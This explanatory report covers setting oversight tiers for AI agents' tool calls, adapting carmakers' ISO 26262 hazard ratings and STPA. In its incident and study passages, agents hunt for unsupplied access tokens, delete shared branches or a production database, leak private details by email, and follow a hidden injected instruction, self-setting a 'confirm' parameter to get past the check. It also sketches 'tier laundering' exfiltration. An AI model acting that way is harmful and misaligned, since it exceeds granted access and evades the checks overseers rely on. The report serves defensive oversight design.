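# Assigning oversight tiers to AI agents' actions before deployment with hazard analysis

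## Agents, tool calls and tiers of oversight

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. The tools let it run commands, change databases, send messages and move money, and some of those actions do damage when they go wrong. Before deploying an agent, a team can decide which actions it may take freely, which need a check first, and which are blocked. Engineers in other industries make comparable decisions through hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system can cause harm. Carmakers, for instance, rate each hazard for severity, exposure and controllability.

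Definitions of an agent vary. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes agents as usually planning, deciding and acting over several steps with some independence. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) starts from an older textbook definition, under which an agent is anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Claude developer Anthropic, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions. The emphasis on tools is the most useful here because a team can list an agent's tools and review them one by one, which it cannot do with an agent's decisions.

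### From a request to a change in the world

Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that a developer specifies which operations, or tools, are available and what inputs each one takes. To use a tool, the model replies with a structured request, known as a tool call, that names the tool and supplies its arguments (the specific inputs, such as a file name or a recipient). Other software, not the model, then runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which either makes another request or finishes.

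Oversight can take place between the request for a tool call and its execution, when the software that receives the call can run it, hold it for a check, or refuse it. For a few tools, including web search, Anthropic's own servers run the operation, and the developer's software usually receives notice of the call only once it is complete. The developer's main decision for these tools is whether to enable them.

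The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gives an example in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts (tests are short programs that check whether other code behaves as it should). The model first requests the command that runs the tests, and three fail. It then asks to read the file, read its test file, edit auth.ts and run the tests again, and all three pass. It finishes with a short written report and no further calls. The user specified none of these five tool calls, one of which changed the file, and a bigger task can involve dozens.

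If an agent's code edit is wrong, a programmer can usually restore the old version, but other changes are harder to reverse. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical calendar agent with tools for listing events, changing an event and sending email. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting to three o'clock, and the user agrees. The agent then moves the meeting and emails the colleagues an explanation that reveals the private appointment. No attacker was involved, and each tool worked as designed, but the user had agreed only to the new time and never saw the email.

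### Action classes and five tiers

The model composes its tool calls as it works, so a team cannot rate every call in advance. The team can instead rate action classes, which are groups of tool calls similar enough to rate together, such as "delete a storage volume" or "send an email to someone outside the company".

A tool's name is a poor guide to which class a call belongs in. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a study of when a small model should hand a step over to a larger one, labels tool calls from R0 (read-only) to R3 according to reversibility and blast radius, which is how many files, systems or people one action can affect. The label applies to the call together with its arguments, so a delete command with a narrow filter and the same command with no filter can fall into different classes. The name is least informative for a tool that runs shell commands (typed instructions that operate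 a computer), because it can do nearly anything. Claude Code therefore lets users approve specific command patterns in advance. Even those can be too broad, because a rule that allows any Python program to run allows almost any action. Anthropic suspends such rules when an automatic reviewer takes over from the user.

An oversight tier is the supervision that every tool call in a class gets. The five tiers below are an illustration created for this report and do not come from a standards body.

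| Tier | What happens to a call | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It runs, and the software logs it | Looking up a customer's order |
| 1 | It runs, the software logs it, and someone later reviews a sample | Resetting an employee's password |
| 2 | It runs only if it passes an automatic check | Running a command that contacts an unfamiliar website |
| 3 | It runs only if it passes the automatic check and a person approves it | Paying an invoice above a set amount |
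| 4 | The agent has no way to make the call | Changing the agent's own permissions |

Most of the tiers resemble oversight already in use. Dayos, an automation company that IMDA presents as a case study, lets its support agent handle password resets without an engineer and has a reviewer audit a sample of the records every two weeks, which is close to Tier 1. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model examines a pending tool call alongside the user's messages and allows or blocks it, which corresponds to Tier 2. A check can also be a fixed rule, such as a spending limit.

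For Tier 4, how the decision is enforced matters as much as the decision itself. A written instruction not to use a tool leaves the tool available, and the model may not follow the instruction. IMDA recommends access controls that block the call at the tool itself, especially for riskier actions.

The published scheme closest to this one is in *Agentic Accountability* (Bahidika, 2026), which sorts single actions into four tiers: auto, notify, approve and forbid. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has three: automatic approval, notification and required approval. Both include a tier in which the agent goes ahead and the user gets a notice with a chance to cancel, within 30 seconds in the *Guide*'s example. The table above has no such tier because a short window to cancel protects only a user who happens to be looking.

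The same tier number can mean different things in different schemes. Dayos's Tier 3 covers the production deployments and security changes that its agent never touches, which would be Tier 4 in this report. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Tier 3 means review by the classifier, which would be Tier 2 in this report.

Tiers can only hold actions back, so they cannot express a requirement to act. Doshi and colleagues have rules that block a tool call, allow it or ask the user to confirm it, but they also add a rule that requires the calendar agent to email every attendee after it moves a meeting. An agent that moves the meeting and tells nobody causes trouble that a stricter tier for email would not prevent.

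### Why a team decides before deployment

Speed is one reason it is hard for a person to judge each tool call on its merits. Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working to when it stops, lasted around 45 seconds, and a turn can include several calls. The longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, so a reviewer might have to watch for most of an hour. People also seem to be less involved when tasks are more complex. On the simplest tasks, 87% of tool calls had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones, and Anthropic regards these figures as upper bounds.

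Stopping the agent at every step would not solve the problem, because people tire of constant approval requests. Users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Approving every step would also use most of their attention on harmless calls. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of a sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents were irreversible. That is still about 8,000 calls, and a person's time is best spent reviewing those. The estimate is rough because a Claude model classified the calls and could not always tell a real action from a test. Nearly half the calls also came from software engineering, where actions are comparatively easy to undo.

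The other reason is that somebody has to answer for the result. Bahidika divides responsibility among the developer who builds the agent, the organisation that deploys it and the person who gives it a goal, in proportion to the control each one has. In one of the paper's scenarios, a shop's agent misreads an ambiguous message and issues a small refund that the customer was not due. The shop bears most of the blame because it set the refund limit and the approval rules. Bahidika also observes that the line between free and supervised actions often follows technical convenience, and the agent gets whatever tools the developer has connected. This sets the tiers without anyone having considered them. A list that a named person approved before launch at least shows who accepted which risk and why.

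IMDA reports that before Dayos's agent went live, the company scored every type of support ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a human could realistically review each step. About 60% of tickets went to full automation, 30% to a tier where an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix, and the last 10% to people. These are the company's own figures, and they don't measure how often it assigned tickets to the right tier.

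Before deployment, a team knows which tools the agent has, what permissions they carry and whether backups exist, but not what users will ask for, how the model will interpret their requests, or what the agent will find in files and web pages, some of which may contain instructions that an attacker planted. Anthropic gives examples adapted from its internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a codebase), and the agent issued a delete command for branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete whichever job had the most similar name. In the first case, a team could have foreseen that an agent might delete a shared branch, but could hardly have foreseen which request would lead it to do so.

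Sequences of actions are even harder to foresee. Bahidika uses the term "tier laundering" for a series of low-tier actions that adds up to a high-tier result, such as reading a password file once and then sending out its contents in 25 small messages. Bahidika sketches a detector that counts sensitive actions and raises the tier once a count passes a threshold, but has not tested it. A tier set before launch is therefore a forecast about a class of actions, and the team should expect to revise it. IMDA advises a gradual rollout with continuous monitoring for much the same reason.

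### Models, systems and single actions

Developers and regulators also sort AI into risk levels at two larger scales, and it is easy to confuse those with the tiers above.

The largest unit is the model. OpenAI uses two capability levels, High for a model that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical for one that could open unprecedented routes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) places GPT-6 Astra, released in September, at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to reach it. This level is a judgement about what the model could do with the right tools and access, so it is not enough to decide whether a particular shop should let its agent issue refunds.

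Tiers can also be assigned to a whole agent system, meaning a model together with its tools, permissions and human supervisors. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* grades agents by the role left to the user, from operator to observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) scores a hypothetical tool-using agent on a set of risk dimensions and rates it "Tier 3: High Risk", mainly because it accesses other systems and data can leave it by several routes. The European Union's AI Act also assigns its risk categories to entire systems.

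A grade of this kind helps an organisation decide whether to deploy an agent and how closely to examine it first, but it is too coarse for overseeing the agent in operation. The calendar agent reads events, which is harmless in itself, and sends email, which can expose someone's medical history. Under a single "high risk" label, both actions would get the same check or neither would get one. This report therefore assigns tiers to single actions, so one agent can pass through several tiers during a task.

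Tier 4 assumes that an agent can't take an action once the tool for it is removed. That assumption looks weaker for a model that can find unknown security flaws without human guidance.

### What makes the tiers hard to trust

The first of three difficulties with assigning tiers this way is that competent people rate the same thing differently. Bahidika derived tiers from three annotators' descriptions of the same AI incidents and compared the results for each pair of annotators. Agreement ranged from 0.58 to 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators were describing events that had already happened, but a team rating an action before launch has to imagine the event first, which probably leaves more room to differ.

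The risk of an action also depends on where it takes place. In Bahidika's example, an email that an agent sends inside a closed test environment needs little more than a log entry, but the same email from an executive's account may need a person's approval. Anthropic makes a similar point about pushing code (uploading it to a shared repository), which is routine when the repository is the team's own and a leak when it is public. Assigning a tier to "send email" or "push code" therefore requires a guess about the setting, which can change after launch while the tier stays the same.

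The obvious way to test a set of tiers is to compare it with past failures, but the public record of these is incomplete. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, held 1,449 incidents in April 2026, but Bahidika found only 177 with the consensus classifications needed to assign a tier. Some cases become known because the person affected reports them, as when a customer of the software company Replit described how its agent had deleted a production database. Others stay in private logs, such as Anthropic's record of an agent uploading an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and outsiders learn of them only if the company publishes them. A catalogue of incidents also leaves out the calls of the same class that ran without trouble, so it cannot give a failure rate for any action.

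## How carmakers rate a hazard by severity, exposure and controllability

Carmakers also have to judge failures before they happen. Their written procedure for this, hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), is part of ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, which covers the risk of injury from faulty electronics and software. A team starts with a description of a system and rates each way the system could hurt someone. The rating, called the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), runs from A (least strict) to D (most strict).

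The second edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) contains the current procedure. It replaced the 2011 edition, and ISO has marked it for revision. Work on a new Part 3 began in October 2024, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page from DIN, the German standards institute. The third edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, which covers vocabulary, was still a working draft in March 2026. Some of the research below used the 2011 edition of Part 3, but the table that turns the three ratings into an ASIL is the same in both editions.

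### From a system to a hazardous event

The team first defines the "item", the function under analysis, such as the steering or the airbag. Under ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2011), the definition covers what the item is for, its operating modes, the conditions it works in, the laws that apply and any known ways it fails. It also sets the boundary between the item and other systems.

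Next, the team lists the item's possible malfunctions. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) names brainstorming, records of past quality problems, and failure mode and effects analysis (a review of how each part can fail and the effects of each failure) as typical sources.

The team rates each malfunction in combination with a driving situation, because the same fault can be harmless in one place and deadly in another. Each combination that could hurt someone is a hazardous event. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018), a guide to the rest of the standard, gives the example of a car that makes sudden jerky movements as it starts to cross an intersection. Whether this ends in an accident depends on who is in the way and whether anyone can regain control of the car, so the standard rates exposure and controllability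 as well as severity.

### The three ratings

The definitions below follow Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Less than once a year for the great majority of drivers | 99% or more of drivers or other road users can usually avoid harm |
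| 2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | A few times a year for the great majority of drivers | 90% or more can usually avoid harm |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Once a month or more for an average driver | Less than 90% can usually avoid harm |
| 4 | (no such class) | Almost every drive, on average | (no such class) |

Two of these scales are easy to misread. Exposure measures how often the car is in the situation, not how often the part fails. A brake fault that might occur once in a million cars still gets E4 if the dangerous situation is ordinary motorway driving, because analysts assume the fault has happened and rate what would follow. A high controllability number means that people have little control, which is the opposite of what the name suggests.

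Under the 2018 edition, a team with reasonable doubt between two classes should choose the higher one (Schranner, Abassi Misheni and Warnecke, 2020, *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development*).

The team then looks up the ASIL:

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
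| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

QM stands for "quality management" and means that the carmaker's normal engineering practice is enough, so the standard adds no safety requirements. Half of the 36 combinations are rated QM, and only one is rated D.

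Schildbach's shortcut reproduces the whole table by adding the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A sum of 6 or less gives QM, as does a zero in any of the three ratings.

Every hazardous event with an ASIL then needs a safety goal, a short statement of what the item must prevent or ensure. The goal has the same ASIL as its event. If the team merges similar goals, the merged goal takes the highest ASIL among them.

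### A worked example

Companies rarely publish these analyses, but *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) contains a complete one. The vehicle is a German truck that protects road workers by driving behind them on the hard shoulder of a motorway. It runs with nobody aboard at the work site, at up to 12 km/h, and a driver takes it there and back on ordinary roads.

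Suppose the truck steers without any command while the driver is taking it to a site. It could run head-on into oncoming traffic or a tree, so severity is S3. Every job includes such a drive, so exposure is E4. The team rated controllability C3 because, in the experience of Bosch's steering division, people cannot control a vehicle when a failure turns the steering to its full angle. These ratings add up to 10, which gives ASIL D. The safety goal is to prevent unintended steering.

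Other malfunctions on the same drive come out lower:

| Malfunction with a driver aboard | S | E | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers without a command | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| Brakes as hard as it can, with anti-lock working | S2 | E4 | C3 | C |
| Switches to a stationary mode and slows to a halt | S2 | E4 | C2 | B |
| Accelerates without a command | S3 | E4 | C0 | QM |

In the bottom row, the possible injuries are as bad as in the steering case, but the team judged the event controllable in general because a heavy truck gains speed slowly and the driver brakes by instinct. That judgment scores zero for controllability, so the event does not get the ASIL A that its sum of 7 would normally give.

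The analysis also changed the design. When the truck is unmanned, it must not cross the line between the hard shoulder and the traffic. This goal at first received ASIL D, which put the strictest requirements on the cameras, the control software and the steering. The team then added a limit on the steering angle. With the limit in place, a faulty truck drifts into the next lane slowly enough for other drivers to react. The controllability rating therefore improved and the goal fell to ASIL B, while the steering limit itself had to meet ASIL D.

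### Why the rating leaves out the item's own safety mechanisms

Schranner and colleagues note that the team rates the item as if it had no internal safety mechanisms. The team leaves them out because the ASIL determines how carefully the carmaker has to build them. In ISO's airbag example, the hazard is that the airbag goes off without a crash. The design can guard against this with two independent acceleration sensors and two firing circuits, so that a single fault cannot set off the airbag. If the team counted the second sensor while rating the hazard, the hazard would look minor, the ASIL would drop, and the carmaker would no longer have to build that sensor to a high standard.

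The driver does count, because the driver is not part of the item. The steering limit on the German truck also fits the rule, since it lowered one goal's rating only because the limit itself received the strict rating.

A team can easily repeat this circular reasoning with an agent. It might rate "delete a storage volume" as low-risk because a person approves every deletion, and later remove the approval step because the action is rated low-risk.

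### What an ASIL buys

According to ISO, an ASIL specifies which of the standard's requirements apply to the development work. Khastgir and colleagues illustrate this with the tests for individual units of software. The standard highly recommends testing against the written requirements at every level from A to D. It recommends fault injection, in which engineers deliberately cause errors to see how the software responds, at levels A to C and highly recommends it at D. It recommends comparing the finished code with the design model at levels A and B and highly recommends it at C and D. This change at level C adds considerable cost.

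Hardware also has numerical targets. Schildbach gives a limit of 10 dangerous random failures per billion hours of operation for ASIL D, and 100 for B and C. Software has no such target because it does not wear out or fail at random. Its errors come from wrong specifications and coding mistakes. Testing cannot cover every case, so the standard relies on a disciplined development process.

The ASIL governs how rigorously engineers design and test a car's systems, including any fault detector or warning light. It doesn't put anyone in charge of watching the car after it is sold. An oversight tier, by contrast, applies while the agent is running, so converting ratings into tiers needs a different justification from the one behind the ASIL table.

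### Problems with the arithmetic

The three scales are ordinal, which means they rank things without measuring the distance between ranks, like finishing places in a race. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, objects that addition has no defined meaning on such a scale. Assigning a 3 to both "fatal" and "once a month" does not make it meaningful to add them.

Adding the scores is partly defensible because Krisper describes the scales as roughly logarithmic, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original values. If each step up meant ten times the risk, the sum would track the product of the three factors. Controllability comes close to this, since at most 1% of people fail to avoid harm in C1 and at most 10% in C2. Exposure does not, because steps that each add one point multiply the frequency by very different amounts. Going from a few times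 a year to once a month multiplies it by perhaps three or four, while going from once a month to almost every drive multiplies it by thirty or more for someone who drives daily.

Uneven steps like these can put risks in the wrong order. Krisper repeats an example from the risk analyst Anthony Cox and colleagues, based on a rating table in a United States military standard. One fuel system leaks an ounce five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. The table rates the weekly leak as high and the more frequent one as medium, although the frequent leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week. The example comes from outside the car industry, but it is a useful warning for agents because they can repeat a small error thousands of times.

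The borders between classes are also vague. Krisper asks where "a few times a year" (E2) ends and "once a month or more" (E3) begins, and whether the "great majority" of drivers means 51% or 99%. A team can measure exposure by how often a situation occurs or by its share of driving time, and switching between the two can change the class. The German truck analysis leaves the border between controllability classes similarly unclear. The team gave the same reason, word for word, for rating the gentle halt C2 and the hard braking C3, which was that many drivers follow too closely and a driver 35 metres behind needs 1.5 seconds to react. The harder braking plausibly explains the higher rating, but the written reason does not define the boundary between C2 and C3.

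The vague borders between classes matter more because a lower rating saves money. Krisper estimates that dropping from ASIL D to ASIL C halves the development effort, and Khastgir and colleagues describe an industry "always driven towards lower ASIL values" to save costs. The rule to pick the higher class when in doubt is only a weak protection against this pressure, because the people who decide whether a doubt is reasonable often work for the company that would pay for the stricter rating. Experts rating the same hazardous event can reach results as far apart as QM and ASIL C.

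A related complaint is that the standard gives no way to tell whether the levels are strict enough. *Risk Management Core* (2023), a study of how to represent risk explicitly in automated driving, finds that ISO 26262 states neither the acceptable risk behind each ASIL nor how much the extra work has to reduce the risk.

Krisper proposes replacing the classes with estimates of actual quantities and their uncertainty. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) likewise argues that even approximate numbers often lead to more consistent decisions than purely qualitative ratings, but it calls for data to support the numbers in high-risk cases. Such data are often missing. Stolte and colleagues had investigated a few questions of exposure, such as how often vehicles make emergency stops on the hard shoulder, but they based their severity and controllability ratings entirely on expert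 opinion. Expressing those opinions as numbers would have made the assumptions easier to challenge but no better supported. The classes are probably good enough to separate the extremes, since any sensible method would rate uncontrolled steering on a public road near the top. They are least reliable in the middle, where a difference of one point can determine whether any extra requirements apply.

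### When nobody is driving

The controllability rating assumes a driver who can step in. Schildbach expects that in a highly automated car the rating will generally rise to C3, because the person inside may have no training or may be unable to drive at all. Under C3, nine of the twelve combinations of severity and exposure in the table above get an ASIL, compared with three under C1. The ratings would also become less informative, because controllability would rarely vary.

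Because the unmanned truck has no driver or passengers, its controllability rating depends on other road users. Stolte and colleagues rated how likely they would be to avoid the truck as it drifted out of the hard shoulder. They chose C1 for a car driver who can see it and C2 for a truck driver in a convoy, because the truck in front blocks the view. The collision would be more severe for the car (S3) than for the convoy truck (S2), which offsets the difference in controllability. With exposure at E4, both events add up to 8 and get ASIL B.

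Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Quantitative Risk Norm* that exposure ratings also stop working for self-driving cars. For an ordinary car, a team can take exposure from statistics on how people drive. But a self-driving car partly chooses which situations it gets into, because it sets its own speed and distance. If a fault weakens the brakes, a human driver who expects full braking may hit a pedestrian. A self-driving system that detects the fault can slow down and leave more room, and may then hardly ever need the lost braking power. Exposure therefore depends on the design the team is trying to rate, and using it as an input makes the reasoning circular. The number of possible situations is also close to infinite, so the team cannot show that its list is complete.

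Their alternative, the Quantitative Risk Norm, starts from outcomes. It sets a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, from frightening a pedestrian up to killing one. The team then sorts every conceivable incident into types that leave no gaps and do not overlap, such as "collision with a pedestrian at under 10 km/h", and gives each type a frequency budget. For every class of consequence, the contributions from all the incident types have to stay below the limit:

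f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ < F

Here F is the acceptable frequency of that consequence, and each f is how often one type of incident leads to it. In an invented example from Warg and colleagues, 70% of low-speed collisions with pedestrians cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones. If the budget for these collisions were 10 per billion hours, 7 would count towards the limit for light injuries and 3 towards the limit for moderate ones. The safety goal is to keep such collisions within their budget, and the engineers can decide whether to meet it with better brakes, better sensors or slower driving.

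*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) takes the calculation one step further and derives how often the car may fail in each encounter. If a pedestrian appears every 10 hours on average, and the norm allows one serious collision per 10 million hours, the car may hit at most one pedestrian in a million. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

Another advantage of frequencies is that they can be added together, unlike ASILs. Warg and colleagues point out that the standard treats a goal with ASIL A as satisfied even when it depends on thousands of software elements, each developed to ASIL A, and so can be missed in thousands of ways. Tier laundering, in which an agent reaches a high-risk result through many low-risk actions, exploits the same weakness.

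The proposal has its own problems. Someone has to state how many deaths are acceptable, which Warg and colleagues admit may be controversial, although they think existing standards make the same choice less openly. A limit on total deaths can also be met when the deaths are unfairly distributed, for example if most of those killed are children because they are harder to detect. Budgets also require data, and while carmakers can use national accident statistics, there is no comparable record for agents. A company could still set a budget for frequent, minor errors that show up in its own logs, such as wrong refunds, but it would have too few cases of rare, severe errors to tell whether it was meeting the limit.

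### Harm without a malfunction

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions but not nominal performance, its term for how well a system works when nothing is broken. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns harm from a system that works as built but has an inadequate design or is misused in foreseeable ways. Warg and colleagues give the example of an automatic emergency brake that stops a car for a pedestrian while a heavy truck follows close behind. The brake does what its specification requires, but the truck may hit the car.

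*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) shows how ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can lead to different conclusions about the same hazard. Its example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the perception software mistakes an unsuitable road for a suitable one, the feature may switch on when the driver still needs to steer. The ISO 26262 analysis rated this QM because the driver remains responsible for the car, but the ISO 21448 analysis rated it S2 for severity and C2 for controllability, and found that it needed further assessment. Abbaspour and colleagues warn against taking QM to mean "harmless", especially for AI components, whose errors can come from gaps in the training data even when the hardware and code have no fault.

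Most of an agent's mistakes resemble the ones that ISO 21448 covers. The calendar agent and the agent that tried to delete shared branches both misjudged what the user wanted, while their tools worked as designed. Agents can also malfunction, as when a bug in a database tool returns the wrong customer's record. But a team that copied the ISO 26262 procedure unchanged would look only for malfunctions and miss most of the mistakes agents make. Its list of hazardous events also needs to include tool calls that work correctly but do something the user didn't want.

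The severity scale needs a bigger change. Schildbach notes that ISO 26262 counts only physical injury and damage to health as harm, not damage to property. An agent that wiped a company's customer database without injuring anyone would therefore be rated S0, which leads to a rating of QM.

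## Listing an agent's actions and the ways each can cause harm

A carmaker starts a hazard analysis by defining the item and its boundary. Similarly, a team analyzing an agent starts by listing everything the agent can do, then works out how each action could cause harm. Leaving an action off the list is worse than rating it slightly wrong, because the missing action gets no rating.

### Tools, credentials and reachable systems

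Tools are the easiest part of the inventory. Many agents get theirs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to other software. A program called a server offers the tools, and the application that runs the agent, called the host, forwards the agent's calls to the server and can request its complete list of tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, allows that list to change over time and to depend on the requester's permissions. A team should therefore request the list with the credentials the agent will use in production, and request it again after launch.

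Credentials such as passwords and access tokens belong in the inventory even if nobody meant the agent to use them. In one incident that Anthropic describes, an agent hit a login error during a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Any token it found could have given it access to systems unrelated to the task. The team therefore has to list the systems that each credential gives access to, including shared computing clusters and production databases.

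A team with hundreds of tools may want to automate the search for dangerous ones. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, count a tool as destructive if some call to it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. That definition is a workable first filter, but searching for keywords is a poor way to apply it. Their program looked for suspicious verbs, labels and descriptions in a sample of 1,000 code repositories from the official MCP registry. When they listed every tool in 40 of those repositories, the program had missed 83% of the destructive ones. Language models that read the code seem more dependable. Two human annotators agreed with the models on 51 of the 56 tools the annotators were sure about, and in every disagreement the models had wrongly called a tool destructive.

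### How finely to divide the actions

Action classes have to be narrower than "shell access" but broader than single commands. A sensible rule is to split a class when some of its calls need a different rating and the software can distinguish those calls before they run. If it can't, the whole class has to take the strictest rating that any of its calls needs.

Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, argue for grouping an agent's actions by capability (what the agent can do) rather than by tool. Competing search services give an agent the same capability, while a single GitHub server gives it two different ones, reading proposed code changes and making its own. Rules for each tool would also go out of date quickly.

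The wording of a command can hide its effect. Anthropic's classifier treats a chain of joined commands as one action, and if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script's contents. Entries in the inventory can hide effects too. If the agent can edit the project's tests, the class "run the project's tests" includes running any code the agent might write into them.

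The table below is an illustration of how a team might split the shell tool of a coding agent.

| Action class | Example |
|---|---|
| Read files in the project | Showing the contents of auth.ts |
| Run a fixed tool that the agent cannot edit | Running a code formatter |
| Delete files in the project | Removing an old test file |
| Delete or overwrite shared work | Deleting a branch on the shared server |
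| Send data to an outside service | Posting a script to a public page |
| Use a credential the user did not supply | Logging in with a token found in a configuration file |
| Weaken security or monitoring | Turning off logging |
| Any other command | (unknown) |

The last row is needed because no list of commands is complete, and leaving it out in effect lets every unlisted command run freely. To find missing classes, a team can compare its list with the default block rules in Claude Code's auto mode. There are more than twenty, and they cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work.

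### What tools declare about themselves

MCP servers can attach four hints to each tool, which look like a ready-made risk rating. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* gives these definitions:

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False |
| destructiveHint | The tool can make destructive changes, not just additions | True |
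| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool can interact with an open-ended set of outside entities, as a web search does | True |

The hints have cautious defaults, so a host should assume that an unlabelled tool can destroy data. The current MCP specification, dated 28 July 2026, keeps the hints optional and requires hosts to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The next version is due on 30 March 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026).

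Hints are unreliable evidence partly because nothing forces them to be true. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) acknowledge in a March post that a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. Hints can also be wrong because a developer was careless. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) compared tools' written descriptions with their code and found a mismatch in 9.93% of tools. Of the 2,214 servers studied, 35% had at least one such tool. These figures are for descriptions, not hints, but the same developers usually write both.

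*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found that 58.8% of the 2,766 tools in a random sample of 195 working servers had no hints. On each server, either every tool had hints or none did.

Even an accurate hint covers few of the ways a tool can cause harm. The calendar agent's email tool only adds messages, so its developer could fairly mark it non-destructive, yet it exposed a medical appointment. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, measured how 98,291 tools use the hints and concluded that the vocabulary is too coarse for safe recovery from errors. For example, it cannot fully express how to reverse a call or how to find out whether the call took effect.

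A team also cannot assume that a "destructive" label will trigger a check. Yao and colleagues traced the default behaviour of 41 open-source hosts and developer kits, and the label had no effect in 39 of them. Seven of those 39 prompt the user for approval even before ordinary calls, while the other 32 have no approval step by default.

Some tools run only if the call includes a parameter such as "confirm", but the model can set that parameter itself. Yao and colleagues gave agents such a tool for deleting notes and, in the list of notes, hid an instruction to delete an extra one. Even when the hidden text did not mention the parameter, the model set it in 127 of 169 attempted deletions, so those deletions succeeded.

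Hints are still useful for a first draft of the inventory. A team can probably trust a label that says a tool is destructive, since developers have little reason to exaggerate. For a tool labeled read-only, the team needs to check the code or, better, give the tool an account that has no permission to change anything.

### Working through one action with STPA

The inventory shows what actions the agent can take but not how those actions could go wrong. Engineers in aviation, rail and other high-hazard industries use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to search for such failures. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages, illustrated here with the email the calendar agent sends to tell people a meeting has moved.

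The analysis starts with losses, meaning outcomes that the people affected would find unacceptable. Doshi and colleagues find them by listing those people, asking what each one values, and turning each value into its opposite. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. The other attendees value timely news, so learning of the change too late is also a loss.

The team then identifies hazards, which STPA defines as system states that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. This definition is broader than that of a carmaker's hazardous event, which pairs a malfunction with a driving situation. One hazard here is that an outgoing email contains details the recipient has no right to see. Another is that the calendar shows a different time from the one the attendees believe is correct.

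In the second stage, the team maps who gives commands to whom and what feedback they get in return. The user instructs the agent, which sends commands to the calendar and the mail service. The team can see a weakness from the map before doing any detailed analysis, because the user gets no feedback about what the email says until it has been sent.

The third stage takes each command, or control action, and asks how it could be unsafe in four ways. The answers below are illustrations.

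| Way of being unsafe | The notification email |
|---|---|
| Not given | The agent moves the meeting and tells nobody |
| Wrongly given | The email reveals why the meeting moved |
| Wrong time or order | The email goes out before the calendar has accepted the change, which then fails |
| Wrong duration | The agent stops after notifying half the attendees |

A single email has no duration, although a round of emails can end too soon. Duration applies more naturally to access, such as when an agent keeps a temporary permission after its task is over. A team focused on dangerous tools is most likely to miss the "not given" row.

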